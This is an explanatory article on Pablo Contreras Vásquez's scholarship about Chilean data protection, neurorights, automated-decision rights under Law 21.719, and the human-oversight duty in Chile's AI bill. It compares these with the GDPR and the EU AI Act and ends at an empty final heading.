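# Pablo Contreras Vásquez on AI regulation and data protection in Chile

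## His career and his view of data protection as a constitutional right

Pablo Contreras Vásquez is a Chilean legal scholar who works on constitutional law and personal data protection. He directs the law doctorate at the Universidad Central de Chile. Much of his recent research concerns decisions about people that computer systems make, or help officials and companies make, such as where a patient stands on a hospital waiting list. Chilean law on the subject is new. In May 2024, the government sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems. The official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2024), published a data-protection reform, *Ley Núm. 21.719*, on 13 December 2024. The national cybersecurity agency, ANCI (2025), said in *Los avances que traerá la nueva ley de protección de datos personales* that the reform would take effect in December 2026.

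### Posts and projects

Contreras took his doctorate in law at Northwestern University in the United States and then worked for some years at the Universidad Autónoma de Chile. He was teaching constitutional law there and directing its Centre for Regulation and Consumption when he published *El derecho a la protección de datos personales* (Contreras, 2020), which sets out his view of data protection as a constitutional right. *¿Abriendo la caja de Pandora?* (Contreras Vásquez and Trigo Kramcsák, 2020) examines "legitimate interest", a ground on which an organisation may use personal data without first asking the person concerned. He was still at the Autónoma at the start of 2021, and by 2024 he was signing his work as a professor at the Universidad Central.

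The 2020 article came out of a project on data protection as a limit on access to public information, funded by a starter grant from Fondecyt, Chile's public fund for basic research. Two later projects concern the state's own use of algorithms. According to his research profile at the Universidad Central de Chile, he led a project on the limits of automated decisions in the state administration from April 2023 to March 2026 (Fondecyt 1230895), with the lawyer Pablo Viollier as co-investigator. From May 2023 to April 2025 he was co-investigator, under L. T. Finol Romero, of a project on algorithmic transparency in the public sector.

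He has also advised the government, writing a legal note in November 2025 for the ministerial advisory commission on implementing Law 21.719 (Contreras, 2025). He signed it with his university title, so the note shows that he advised the commission but not that he was a member. His university profile lists no commercial interests in data-protection compliance, but such profiles cover research and might not include an outside consultancy.

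### The basic terms

Personal data are any information about a person who can be identified, either directly or by combining sources. They include public information, such as a telephone number in a directory, as well as private information, such as a medical diagnosis. Lawyers call anything an organisation does with personal data "processing". The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller", and the person the data describe is the "data subject".

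*Intervención, supervisión y control humano en las decisiones automatizadas* (Azuaje Pirela, Coddou Mc Manus and colleagues, 2025), which Contreras co-wrote, defines automated decisions as those that technology takes, or supports, with little or no human involvement. Profiling is narrower and means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a debt. A credit score, for example, is a profile, and refusing a loan because of that score is a decision. The two often occur together, but an official can also automate a decision without profiling anyone, as when a speed camera triggers a fine.

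Chilean drafters have drawn on two European Union laws. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by legislation and explicit consent. The newer law, the EU AI Act, sets duties according to what a system is for and how much harm that use could do. It bans some uses, attaches strict duties to "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest alone. Article 14, for instance, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Whereas the GDPR starts from a person and that person's data, the AI Act starts from a system and its use, an approach that Chile's AI bill partly follows.

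### The 2018 reform

Contreras starts from the Constitution. Article 19 No. 4 guaranteed private life and honour until 2018, when Congress passed Law 21.096 and added the protection of personal data. The amended article leaves the "form and conditions" of processing and protection to statute. By Contreras's count, the 1980 Constitution had gained an entirely new right only once before, when a 2001 reform recognised freedom of artistic creation.

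The text that passed contains much less than the one its sponsors proposed. In 2014, a group of senators led by Felipe Harboe put forward a draft that listed the rights to access one's data, correct errors, have the data deleted and oppose their use, known as the ARCO rights after their Spanish initials. The draft also allowed processing only under a statute or with the person's express consent. A Senate committee dropped the consent rule after Claudio Magliona, a law professor, objected that the concept of consent had kept changing. Later the President's office proposed a substitute text without any of the ARCO rights. Harboe, who had defended the list, came to support the substitute, arguing that a constitution should last and that technology would make the list outdated. The example in the debate was portability, the right to take one's data from one provider to another, which the 2014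 draft did not include.

Contreras thinks this is a poor reason. Naming some powers in a constitution does not stop Congress from adding others by statute, and if portability was the worry, the drafters could have included it. The Constitution already takes this approach in its rule against self-incrimination, which names certain relatives who cannot be forced to testify and lets the law extend the list. He also points out that the legislators paid little attention to the newest European standard, the GDPR. It began to apply in the year the reform passed, but only three people mentioned it in the whole debate.

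### What the right protects

One deputy dismissed the reform as "heavenly music", and another thought it redundant because Article 19 No. 4 already covered the matter. The second objection had some basis, since the Constitutional Tribunal had derived a right to informational self-determination from the protection of private life in 2011. That case concerned the publication of executives' salaries at the state television channel, and the executives lost because the Tribunal gave more weight to the public interest in disclosure.

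Contreras argues that the reform mattered politically, because it put pressure on Congress to modernise the data-protection statute, and procedurally, in relation to remedies. He considers it technically more important that data protection and privacy are different rights. Privacy lets people keep others out of part of their lives, while informational self-determination gives them control over how others use information about them, whether or not it is intimate. Following the German Constitutional Court, he grounds that control in the free development of personality. On this view, people can plan their own lives only if they have a say in where information about them goes, and a state that denies them this treats them as means to someone else's ends.

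His best example is the telephone directory. A company that reads a public number harms nobody's privacy, but whether it may then use the number for a purpose unrelated to the directory is still an open question of data protection law. His second example is weaker. He writes that a customer with a contract can always revoke consent or demand deletion, even though the company has processed the data lawfully. Under the GDPR, at least, a company that needs the data to perform the contract does not rely on consent and can often refuse to delete it. The example does show that people can have powers over their data even when the controller has done nothing wrong, which is all his argument requires.

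Contreras considers data protection a separate right from privacy, even though the constitution puts both in the same clause. Article 19 No. 1 likewise puts physical integrity in the same sentence as the right to life, and nobody treats physical integrity as merely part of that right.

Contreras also distinguishes the right to data protection from a property right. In 2018 twelve deputies proposed that the Constitution should guarantee people ownership of their personal data. Owners can permanently sell what they own, and Deputy Hirsch warned in committee that a property right would allow data to be transferred. Another member wondered whether the state could then expropriate data. The committee rejected the proposal. Contreras agrees with the result, because ownership fits badly with consent that a person can withdraw and with powers that the person keeps over the data after it passes to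 others. He also reads the reform as ruling out an older Chilean theory, which Raúl Bertelsen had defended in 2001, that whoever compiles a database owns its contents.

### Consequences for the legislator and the courts

Contreras argues that Congress probably could not abolish any of the ARCO rights, even though the Constitution no longer lists them. Throughout the debate, participants disagreed about drafting, but nobody denied that the four rights belonged to data protection. The rights could therefore count as part of the essential core of the right to data protection, which Article 19 No. 26 protects from ordinary legislation. Congress may add further rights, such as portability, but may not provide less than the core.

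This argument has a gap because Congress removed the list, and a future majority that wanted more freedom could cite that removal. Contreras words his conclusion with some caution, and his support for it is mostly legislative history. His core also doesn't include a specific right against automated decisions. Law 21.719 introduced Chile's rule on those decisions, Article 8 bis, so the rule's details depend on the statute.

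His 2025 note for the advisory commission applies the same constitutional sentence to a practical question, whether a regulator's circular can justify processing personal data. He answers that only a statute can create a lawful basis for processing. But a private company that receives such an order may be able to argue that the processing is necessary to meet a legal obligation, which Law 21.719 accepts as a basis. Whether the regulator had the power to issue the circular is a separate question that depends on how strictly one reads the Constitution's requirement that the subject be regulated by statute. This is a long-running dispute in Chilean public law, and he takes no side in the note. A company in doubt can ask the Agency, the data-protection authority that the new law creates.

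The 2018 reform let people enforce data protection through the *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional action that a person can file without a lawyer. The alternative was *habeas data*, a claim before an ordinary civil judge in the controller's home district, which a review by the Chamber of Deputies had found slow and costly. But Gloria de la Fuente, a member of the Council for Transparency, told legislators that applicants using the faster route still need a lawyer to argue the case and that the ruling doesn't apply to anyone else's case. Contreras took these concerns seriously and thought the system still lacked a specialised, independent authority. When he finished the article, a Senate committee had just chosen the Council for that role, but Law 21.719 gives it to the separate Agency instead.

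Until then, much depended on judges, because the 1999 statute had neither adequate penalties nor an independent enforcer. Contreras Vásquez, Bordachar Benoit and Ortiz Mesías therefore collected the case law in *Privacidad y protección de los datos personales*. *¿Una segunda oportunidad?*, an article on data protection in a possible new Constitution, found that courts ignored the central features of the data protection right added to the Constitution in 2018.

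### Neurorights

Chile amended its Constitution again in October 2021, when Law 21.383 added to Article 19 No. 1 that science and technology must serve people, and that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Supporters call this the first constitutional recognition of "neurorights", proposed human rights that would protect people from devices that record or alter brain activity.

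Contreras first took part in this debate as one of eleven researchers at the Universidad Autónoma. In *¿Cómo avanzar en los nuevos neuroderechos y en su regulación?*, Barcia Lehmann, Bedecarratz Scholz and colleagues (2021) welcomed the proposals as good for citizens but had technical reservations. They wrote that much of the proposed content was already in the Constitution and that the draft did not define what the new right would protect. They added that leaving the rules of consent to statute could backfire, because a law might presume that patients who receive free treatment for a catastrophic illness agree to interventions in their brains. The sections are not individually signed, so these views belong to all eleven authors.

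Contreras set out his own position in a short commentary on *Girardi v. Emotiv*, which the Supreme Court decided on 9 August 2023. Guido Girardi, the former senator behind the amendment, had bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain and then sued its American maker, Emotiv, over the data. The Court ordered the company to delete the data and told the public health institute and the customs service to assess the device. *En defensa de los neuroderechos* (Sánchez, Colombara and Monti, 2024) collects some forty reactions to the ruling. Most are sympathetic, but his is one of the exceptions.

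He begins with the wording of the 2021 clause, which contains a guideline for science and an instruction to the legislator. In his view, neither creates a right that a person can hold. He then examines the judgment and finds that the clause was not decisive. The missing customs certificate was a breach, but an ordinary one. The Court also found that Emotiv lacked the consent that Chilean law requires for scientific research on a human being, but he doubts that analysing anonymised data amounts to such research. The health institute had already reported that the headset needed no authorisation. By ordering it to look again, the Court in effect invented a power that no statute gives it, to protect what he calls a nonexistent "neuroright".

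Contreras also argues that the Court should have based the deletion order on the right to data protection, which it neither invoked nor analysed. This criticism connects the commentary to his 2020 article. The Court cited Article 19 No. 4 as a guarantee of privacy, although Congress had added a separate right to data protection to that provision five years earlier and the case seemed well suited to applying it.

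On 3 September 2024 he was due to speak on "El mito de los neuroderechos en Chile" (the myth of neurorights in Chile), according to a Universidad del Desarrollo (UDD) conference programme. No published text with that title could be found, so the commentary remains the fullest statement of his case. Other Chilean scholars share his doubts. In *Neurorights in Chile*, Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri criticise the amendment, the ruling and a related bill.

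The defenders base their argument on the technology. Rafael Yuste, the Columbia University neurobiologist who inspired the Chilean campaign, writes in the volume that Sánchez and colleagues edited that the brain is unlike any other organ because it generates all mental life. Companies sell these headsets as consumer electronics. He reports that their contracts claim ownership of users' neural data and that most allow the company to sell the data, while AI makes the recordings steadily easier to decode. In Yuste's view, the Court found a violation of the amendment, and the ruling is a small but very important first step. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* also treats the case as evidence that the constitutional text matters. It relies on the judiciary's own summary, in which the Court found violations of both psychic integrity and privacy.

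These replies make a good case for protecting brain data, but a weaker one that the 2021 clause decided the lawsuit. Yuste partly concedes this when he writes that the Court based its conclusions on earlier case law about sensitive biometric data. He looks to a bill, then before the Chamber of Deputies, that would treat every such headset as a medical device and require the health institute to approve it. Contreras does not endorse that bill in his commentary, but he says that anyone who takes the clause seriously should ask Congress to consider whether the institute needs new powers, since a court cannot grant them.

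## What Law 21.719 lets people demand when a machine decides about them

Law 21.719 adds Article 8 bis, Chile's rule on automated decisions, to the older data-protection act, Law 19.628. In November 2026 Congress voted to postpone the new law until October 2027, so there are no rulings on the article yet and much of what follows is based on its wording.

### Which decisions the article covers

Article 8 bis gives people the right to object to, and not to be subject to, decisions based on automated processing of their personal data, including profiling. The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects on the person or affect them significantly. A dismissal or a refusal of insurance would usually qualify, but a shop's product recommendation normally would not.

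The Chilean provision is modeled on Article 22 of the GDPR. *Access to credit risk data*, an article on the Chilean draft from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes it as a replica. But Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing whose effects are legal or "similarly" significant, and the text in the Diario Oficial has neither word. *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making* (Viollier and Contreras, 2026) identifies both differences as significant. They concern how much human participation takes a decision outside the rule and how seriously the decision must affect the person.

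On its wording, the Chilean article reaches further on both points. Under the GDPR, a company can avoid Article 22 by putting a person in charge of the decision. To prevent token reviews, the European data-protection authorities' joint guidance of 2018 requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and treats routine approval of the computer's output as no review at all. Under the Chilean text, a decision that rests on automated processing seems to be covered even when a competent employee has considered it. The effect on the person must be significant, but it need not be comparable to a legal effect.

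Some Chilean lawyers nevertheless describe the article as a rule about purely automated decisions. The text gives them some support. Its heading refers to "automated individual decisions", and it grants a right to human intervention, which might seem pointless if a human has already intervened. The second argument is weaker, because someone rejected by a junior clerk on the basis of a score may still want a person with more authority to review the decision.

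The broad reading is also hard to apply, because "based on" has no obvious lower limit. Almost every office decision now uses some figure that a computer has calculated from personal data. If a manager weighs a score alongside an interview, two references and a work sample, it is hard to say whether the decision is based on the score. Someone will have to set a limit, perhaps by asking whether the result would have differed without the automated output.

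### The exceptions, and the rights that survive them

The right not to be subject to such a decision has three exceptions. It does not apply when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and the controller, when the person has given prior, express consent, or when a statute provides for the decision and requires safeguards for the person's rights and freedoms.

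These exceptions are close to the European ones, but the Chilean safeguards apply more widely. For every decision based on automated processing, including those under the three exceptions, the controller must secure the person's rights to information and transparency, to an explanation, to human intervention, to express a point of view and to request a review. The GDPR specifies human intervention and the chance to express a point of view and contest the decision only when the decision is based on contract or consent. When legislation authorises the decision, the GDPR leaves the safeguards to that legislation. A Chilean statute that allowed automated decisions could therefore add protections, but it would have to override Article 8 bis openly to remove these.

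The paragraph may reach even further, because it refers to all decisions based on automated processing and does not repeat the condition that the effect be significant. Read literally, it would let someone demand an explanation of a minor decision that they had no right to refuse. But a court could reasonably decide that the condition in the first paragraph applies to the whole article.

Article 22 also restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health data. Chile's Article 8 bis has no equivalent, so a person would have to rely on the law's general rules for sensitive data.

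Human intervention, a hearing and a review are also less distinct than the list suggests. The statute does not specify who must conduct the review, whether that person must be independent of the first decision, or whether they must give reasons. An employer could claim to have complied by having the same supervisor run the same system again. The evidence on how much human reviewers improve decisions is also disputed.

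### The right to an explanation

For some years European lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Article 22 does not mention one. The word "explanation" appears in a recital, a part of the preamble that helps judges interpret the law but is not binding. Article 15, which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

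Viollier and Contreras argue that Chile's legislators deliberately departed from Article 22 by writing the right to an explanation into Article 8 bis. Its inclusion in the text settles that the right exists in Chile. Showing that the legislators also left out "solely" deliberately would take separate evidence from the debates.

The gap with Europe has since narrowed. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may help. Europeans can therefore get an explanation too, though the guarantee is tied to decisions under Article 22. The Chilean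 law's main advantage is now its scope, because it omits the word "solely" and so appears to let people demand an explanation of decisions that a computer only helped to make.

Law 21.719 also imposes two duties that come before any individual explanation. Controllers must publish, on a website or equivalent, that they make automated decisions, with meaningful information about the logic and expected consequences. They must also give meaningful information about the logic to anyone who uses the right of access. In the law-firm commentary *Algorithmic Transparency Redefines Scoring in Chile*, Valenzuela (2026) describes the law as requiring a general explanation of how credit models work, which fits the publication duty well. But if the right to an explanation in Article 8 bis is to add anything, it should give people the reasons for their own result.

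The statute does not define what counts as an explanation. A bank could tell an applicant which types of data its model uses, which of them counted most against her, or what she would have to change to be accepted. The first might not help her at all. Even the second is difficult to provide for a complex AI model, because the factors interact and a simple list of reasons may only approximate what the model did. Viollier and Contreras acknowledge the technical and regulatory problems, especially for AI systems, and leave the future Agency to develop criteria for what the right includes.

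### A prohibition or a right to object

Europeans have also argued about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. A prohibition would bar a company from making a fully automated decision of this kind unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. A right to object would let the company go ahead until the person objects, and most people never will, often because they do not know software made the decision.

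The case for reading Article 22 of the GDPR as a right to object is mainly textual. The article begins "The data subject shall have the right" and sits in the chapter on individual rights, in the same section as the ordinary right to object. The exception for explicit consent supports reading it as a prohibition, since the exception would have little purpose if companies needed no permission. The Spanish book *Decisiones automatizadas en el Reglamento General de Protección de Datos* reads the article as a prohibition, as the European authorities did in their guidance. The Court of Justice effectively settled the question in Europe in December 2023, when it held that the article lays down a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not have to invoke.

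It did not settle whether Chile's law prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them, because Article 8 bis gives people both a right to object and a right not to be subject to them. The second right would be redundant if it only repeated the first, which favours a prohibition. But the safeguards apply to all automated decisions, "including" those under the exceptions, which suggests that some lawful decisions fall outside the exceptions. That makes more sense if a company may act until someone objects. Prohibition seems the better reading, since it gives each right a separate meaning and the consent exception a purpose, but the wording allows either.

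### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A credit bureau calculates a score from her payment history, the bank's software marks the application for refusal, and an employee confirms the refusal without looking at anything else.

Under the GDPR, she first has to show that the decision was solely automated. The employee's click had no influence on the result, so it should not prevent this, but she was not present and may struggle to prove it. In the 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court treated producing a score as itself a decision where the score is decisive for the lender, as IAPP explains. If hers was decisive, she can also take her complaint to the bureau. The effect on her is serious enough for the GDPR, whose preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

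The bank will probably reply that it needed automated scoring to enter into the contract. She can answer that banks assessed borrowers long before they had such software, and the bank can respond that it could not handle today's volume of applications without it. If automated scoring was necessary, the bank may use it but must offer her human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the refusal. Otherwise, the bank needed her consent or a law allowing it to decide this way.

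In Chile, the first step is easier. She has to show that the refusal was based on automated processing, and the score establishes that. On the literal reading, it does not matter whether the employee clicked at once or spent twenty minutes on her file. She should have little trouble with the second step, showing a significant effect. The third is much the same as in Europe, because the bank can invoke the contract exception. But even if the bank succeeds, she keeps the right to an explanation, a hearing, human intervention and a review.

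She would then write to the bank, which has thirty calendar days to answer and can extend that once by another thirty. If the bank refuses, it must give reasons, and she has thirty working days to complain to the Agency. If it does not answer, she can go straight to the Agency. When several controllers hold her data, Article 10 lets her exercise her rights against any of them, which should help if the bank replies that only the bureau knows how the score works. It is still unsettled in Chile whether a bureau's score is itself a "decision".

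A sixty-day wait is a problem because she may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms by then. The law lets someone who objects to processing ask for a temporary block, and the controller must answer that request within two working days, but blocking the use of her data would stall her application. Neither law entitles her to the loan, and a reviewer who takes the score seriously can look at everything again and still refuse.

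### The lawful bases for using the data

Article 8 bis governs the decision, but the bank also needs a legal ground for using the data. Contreras's 2025 chapter *Tratando los datos legalmente* is about these grounds, the "lawful bases" of Law 21.719.

Consent is the general rule. It must be free, informed, specific, given beforehand and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. Article 13 then lists five situations in which a controller needs no consent:

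- the data concern financial or commercial obligations, and the controller follows the law's special rules for them;
- a legal obligation makes the processing necessary, or a statute provides for it;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps the person requested before one;
- the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, and the processing does not affect the person's rights and freedoms;
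- the controller needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

The bank in the example would probably rely on the first or the third. In his note for the ministerial commission, Contreras stresses that the controller, here the bank, must be able to demonstrate the lawful basis and inform the person of it, and that failing in these duties is a serious infringement. If a regulator orders a company to process data on the regulator's behalf, the regulator is the controller and has to supply the proof.

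When he presented the note, he also told the commission that the system of lawful bases for sensitive data was still open to debate, according to the minutes published by the presidency's ministry (Minsegpres, *Acta vigesimosegunda sesión*, 2025). Leaving this open is awkward because the law defines sensitive data broadly, to include health and biometric data, union membership and even a person's socio-economic situation.

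For AI systems, a lawful basis and an exception under Article 8 bis are separate requirements. Legitimate interest, which Contreras Vásquez and Trigo Kramcsák examined when it was still a proposal, is a lawful basis but not one of the exceptions. A company might therefore rely on it to profile its customers and still have no right to use the profile to decide automatically who gets a contract. Customers can also object to the profiling itself, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons.

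The same rules affect the training of AI models. Personal data on a public website are still subject to the law, so a developer who collects them needs a lawful basis and must disclose their source. A company that holds data for one purpose can reuse them to train a model only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, fits within a contract, or rests on new consent or a statute.

Law 21.719 makes a generous exception to its consent rules for free online services, whose business model depends on collecting as much data as possible. The law presumes that consent is not freely given when a company collects it as part of a contract that does not need the data, so an app that charges money and also insists on unnecessary data has to overcome that presumption. The presumption does not apply when consent to the use of data is the only thing the company asks for in return for its service.

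### Cameras, fingerprints and location at work

Six days after the article on explanations, Viollier and Contreras published *Videovigilancia, control biométrico y seguimiento geolocalizado de trabajadores*, on video surveillance, biometric checks and location tracking of workers under Law 21.719, according to his profile at the Universidad Central de Chile. The law has no exemption for employers. In a January 2026 presentation, the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS, 2026) told companies that the law covers all processing of personal data at work, starting with recruitment, and that they must put their data-protection policies into employment contracts or internal rules.

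Consent is a poor basis for any of these practices because someone who needs the job cannot easily refuse. The presumption against consent also applies if the employer asks for data that the employment contract does not require. An employer is therefore more likely to argue that the monitoring is necessary for the contract, required by law, or justified by a legitimate interest. The employer must also collect no more data than it needs.

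The three technologies raise different problems. The main one with cameras is a change of purpose. An employer that installs them to prevent theft and later adds software to measure how long each cashier pauses must justify this new use of the recordings. Fingerprints and face scans taken at the entrance are sensitive data, so the employer faces the uncertainty that Contreras described to the commission. An ordinary card reader would usually avoid that problem.

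Location data are not on the list of sensitive data, but they can easily be used to profile people. The law's definition of profiling expressly includes assessments of a person's work performance, behaviour, location or movements. A delivery company whose software ranks drivers by their routes and stopping times is profiling them. If it uses the ranking to cut their shifts or dismiss them, Article 8 bis applies, and the drivers can demand an explanation even if a manager signed the letter notifying them. The company could invoke the contract exception. It would have a reasonable case for assigning routes automatically, but a much weaker one for dismissals, because employers have always been able to decide those without software.

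### The postponement

Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The Agency should have been running by 1 June, but in late August Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that it did not yet exist. The associations of large companies were asking for a delay, arguing that they had no legal certainty without the Agency. An El Mostrador opinion column, *La insoportable levedad de los nombramientos* (2026), partly blames a failed first attempt to appoint the Agency's leadership, in which the proposed names came with no guarantee of cross-party balance.

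On 1 September the government sent the Senate a bill to postpone the law's entry into force to 1 December 2027. It wanted more time to implement the law gradually and set up the Agency, according to the law firm Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026). The bill would also enlarge the Agency's governing council from three members to five. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that the Senate's constitution committee unanimously approved the idea on 20 October.

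Critics accepted some delay but not a full year. In an interview for Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026), Marcelo Drago, a former head of the Council for Transparency, argued for six months at most, and only to install the Agency. Felipe Harboe, the former senator behind the 2014 constitutional proposal, told the committee that the law should apply in stages and that its substantive rules should stay in force. His approach has merit because the case for waiting is stronger for some provisions than for others. Companies can reasonably ask what an "explanation" must contain before they face fines over one, but they need much less guidance to correct a wrong address.

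Congress postponed the law until 15 October 2027, as 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported on 18 November. The Chamber's vote left the postponement bill ready to become law. The bill provides for appointing the council early, and the government expects the Agency to set its criteria before October, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). A column in the same paper, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the state uses them to appoint the council, install the Agency and publish its guidance on time.

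On 2 December President Kast proposed Sandra Quijada, Carmen Domínguez, Leonardo Soto, Juan Francisco Galli and Roberto Godoy. They need the votes of two-thirds of the senators (Zecchetto, 2026, *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso*).

No record of the postponement's promulgation or publication had been found by 5 December 2026. The publication date matters because a Chilean law binds only once it is published, and Law 21.719 was originally due to take effect on 1 December. According to a September bulletin from the law firm Cariola (2026), the bill as submitted gave the President ten days after publication to make the first appointments if less than a year remained before the deadline. Nominations on 2 December would be consistent with publication in late November but do not prove it.

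Contreras has made no traceable public statement for or against the delay. Drago also teaches at the Universidad Central, but he was speaking for himself. But the delay holds up the work that Viollier and Contreras assign to the Agency, because there is still no council to decide what counts as an explanation.

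## The AI bill's risk levels and its duty of human oversight

Article 8 bis protects people from decisions based on their personal data, while Chile's AI bill would regulate AI systems, including those that use no personal data. The bill combines a proposal that deputies introduced in 2023 with one that President Gabriel Boric's government sent to Congress in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies has passed it and the Senate is considering it. On 4 December 2026, the government of Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, filed a looser text to replace it.

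Contreras and three co-authors analysed the bill in their 2025 article on human oversight (Azuaje Pirela et al.). They worked from the May 2024 text and warned that Congress might change it before the article appeared.

### Four levels of risk

The AI bill, as Boric's government introduced it, sorts uses of AI into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial*, 2024). Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, said that an algorithm meant to influence emotions is not the same as one that recommends music (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley*, 2024).

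The bill bans AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk. These include systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit the weaknesses of a particular group. They also include social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and leads to unfair treatment, and facial recognition databases built by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The bill also bans real-time biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions, as CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reports.

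High-risk systems are those that could harm health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights, especially if they fail or someone misuses them. They would remain legal, but Article 8 of the bill would require them to have risk management, controls on the data they use, technical documentation, logs, transparency measures and human oversight. CNN Chile names education, employment, health and public order as areas with stricter duties.

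Limited-risk systems pose only a minor danger of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who interact with them. All other systems fall under "no evident risk".

Fines depend on how serious the breach is and can reach 20,000 UTM (a monthly tax unit that Chile adjusts for inflation), or about 1.46 billion pesos (US$1.42 million) at early December 2026 values. The EU AI Act's highest fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Chilean maximum would badly hurt a local start-up but might have little effect on a multinational.

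The bill that Boric's government presented gave the data-protection Agency the power to impose penalties. In November 2026 the Senate described the supervisor less specifically, as an institution that the bill would set up to monitor compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines. If the Agency keeps its role, the postponement of Law 21.719 also affects AI regulation.

### Where the bill departs from the European law

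The bill's four risk levels and some of its wording come from the EU AI Act, whose influence the message to Congress acknowledges. Article 4 of the bill requires AI systems to be tools that serve human beings, respect dignity and personal autonomy, and work in a way that people can properly control and monitor. A recital of the EU AI Act contains nearly the same sentence. Azuaje Pirela and colleagues note that many expect the Act to shape law elsewhere, which scholars call the "Brussels effect".

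The EU AI Act and the Chilean bill differ most in who decides what counts as high risk. The Act lists the areas in its annexes, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to essential services. The Chilean bill defines the category in general terms and leaves the list to a regulation from the science ministry, on a proposal from a new technical advisory council. A regulation is easier to update when the technology changes, but Congress would vote without knowing which systems the main duties cover, and a minister who disliked the duties could keep the list short without asking Congress.

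According to Semanario Local, companies would then classify their own systems against the list, without any certification or analysis before the systems enter the market. The Chilean authorities would therefore find many classification errors only after a complaint or an audit. In Europe, by contrast, providers must assess a high-risk system before selling it, although for many uses they do the assessment themselves.

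The Chilean bill is stricter than the EU AI Act in two respects. Its general principles, including human control, would bind every operator within its scope, whereas the EU act imposes no mandatory duties on minimal-risk systems. In its message, the government also objects to systems that assess people's emotions at work, in schools, at borders and in criminal justice, while the European ban covers only workplaces and education.

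### The duty of human oversight

Both laws require human oversight of high-risk systems and require the systems to be designed for it. The European rules are far more detailed. They are set out in Article 14 and in Article 26, which covers the organisations that use the systems.

| | EU AI Act | Chile's AI bill, Article 8 (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The same, plus democracy and the environment |
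| Who oversees | People with the competence, training and authority for it | People with technical training for it |
| What they must be able to do | Understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret results, override them and stop the system | Not specified |
| How strict | In proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context | In proportion to the risk and the setting |
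| Special rule | Two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions | None |

The most important word missing from the Chilean column is "authority", because a technician may fully understand a hospital's triage software and still have no power to move a patient up the list. The European text also separates the duties of the company that makes the system from those of the organisation that uses it, so a hospital cannot claim that oversight was the manufacturer's responsibility. The Chilean duty mostly concerns design and development. Azuaje Pirela and colleagues conclude that the European law says more about how to carry out oversight, and that it is undetermined whether the Chilean duty applies before or after a decision.

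The article also reports a dispute about how these duties fit with data-protection law. Some European commentators think Article 14 could leave Article 22 of the GDPR applying to few decisions, because a system under human oversight no longer decides "solely" by automated means. Guillermo Lazcoz, a Spanish legal scholar, replies that Article 14 only requires that people be able to oversee the system. How much they intervene depends on other laws and on the organisation using it. Lazcoz has the better argument, since a decision is still automated if people could have intervened but didn't. This is less of a concern in Chile, because Article 8 bis omits the word "solely".

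### Why involve a person at all

Azuaje Pirela and colleagues give several reasons for putting a person into an automated process, some of which do not depend on the person being good at the task.

The most common reason for human oversight is that a reviewer is supposed to notice and correct wrong or biased results. The authors accept that machines are already more accurate than people at some tasks, and that an organisation may automate even when the machine is slightly worse, because it is much cheaper. They also note that there are still few sector-specific technical standards for establishing when AI outperforms people.

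A related reason for human oversight is that automated systems can mishandle exceptional cases. A system works within its programmed logic and data, so it can miss a fact that nobody thought to include. Lawyers know this problem from hard cases, where applying a rule mechanically defeats its purpose.

Other reasons are moral and political. One is human dignity and the human capacity for moral reasoning, which the authors present as possibly different in kind from anything AI does. Another is democratic legitimacy. People accept trial by jury, even though jurors may not be the most accurate judges of fact, because they think fellow citizens should decide. The authors also mention the empathy a person can expect from an official, and the danger that automation spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody has to answer for the result.

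The last reason is trust. People may accept an opaque system more readily if they know that someone is watching it.

These reasons lead to different rules. If the aim is to correct errors, the law should require a human reviewer only where reviewers do better than the machine. If the aim is to protect dignity or legitimacy, some decisions should belong to people even where the machine is more accurate, an idea that the Spanish jurist Juli Ponce calls a "reserve of humanity". Article 8 of the bill mentions only preventing risks, which is closest to the first aim, so its justification depends heavily on whether human oversight works.

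### Whether reviewers improve decisions

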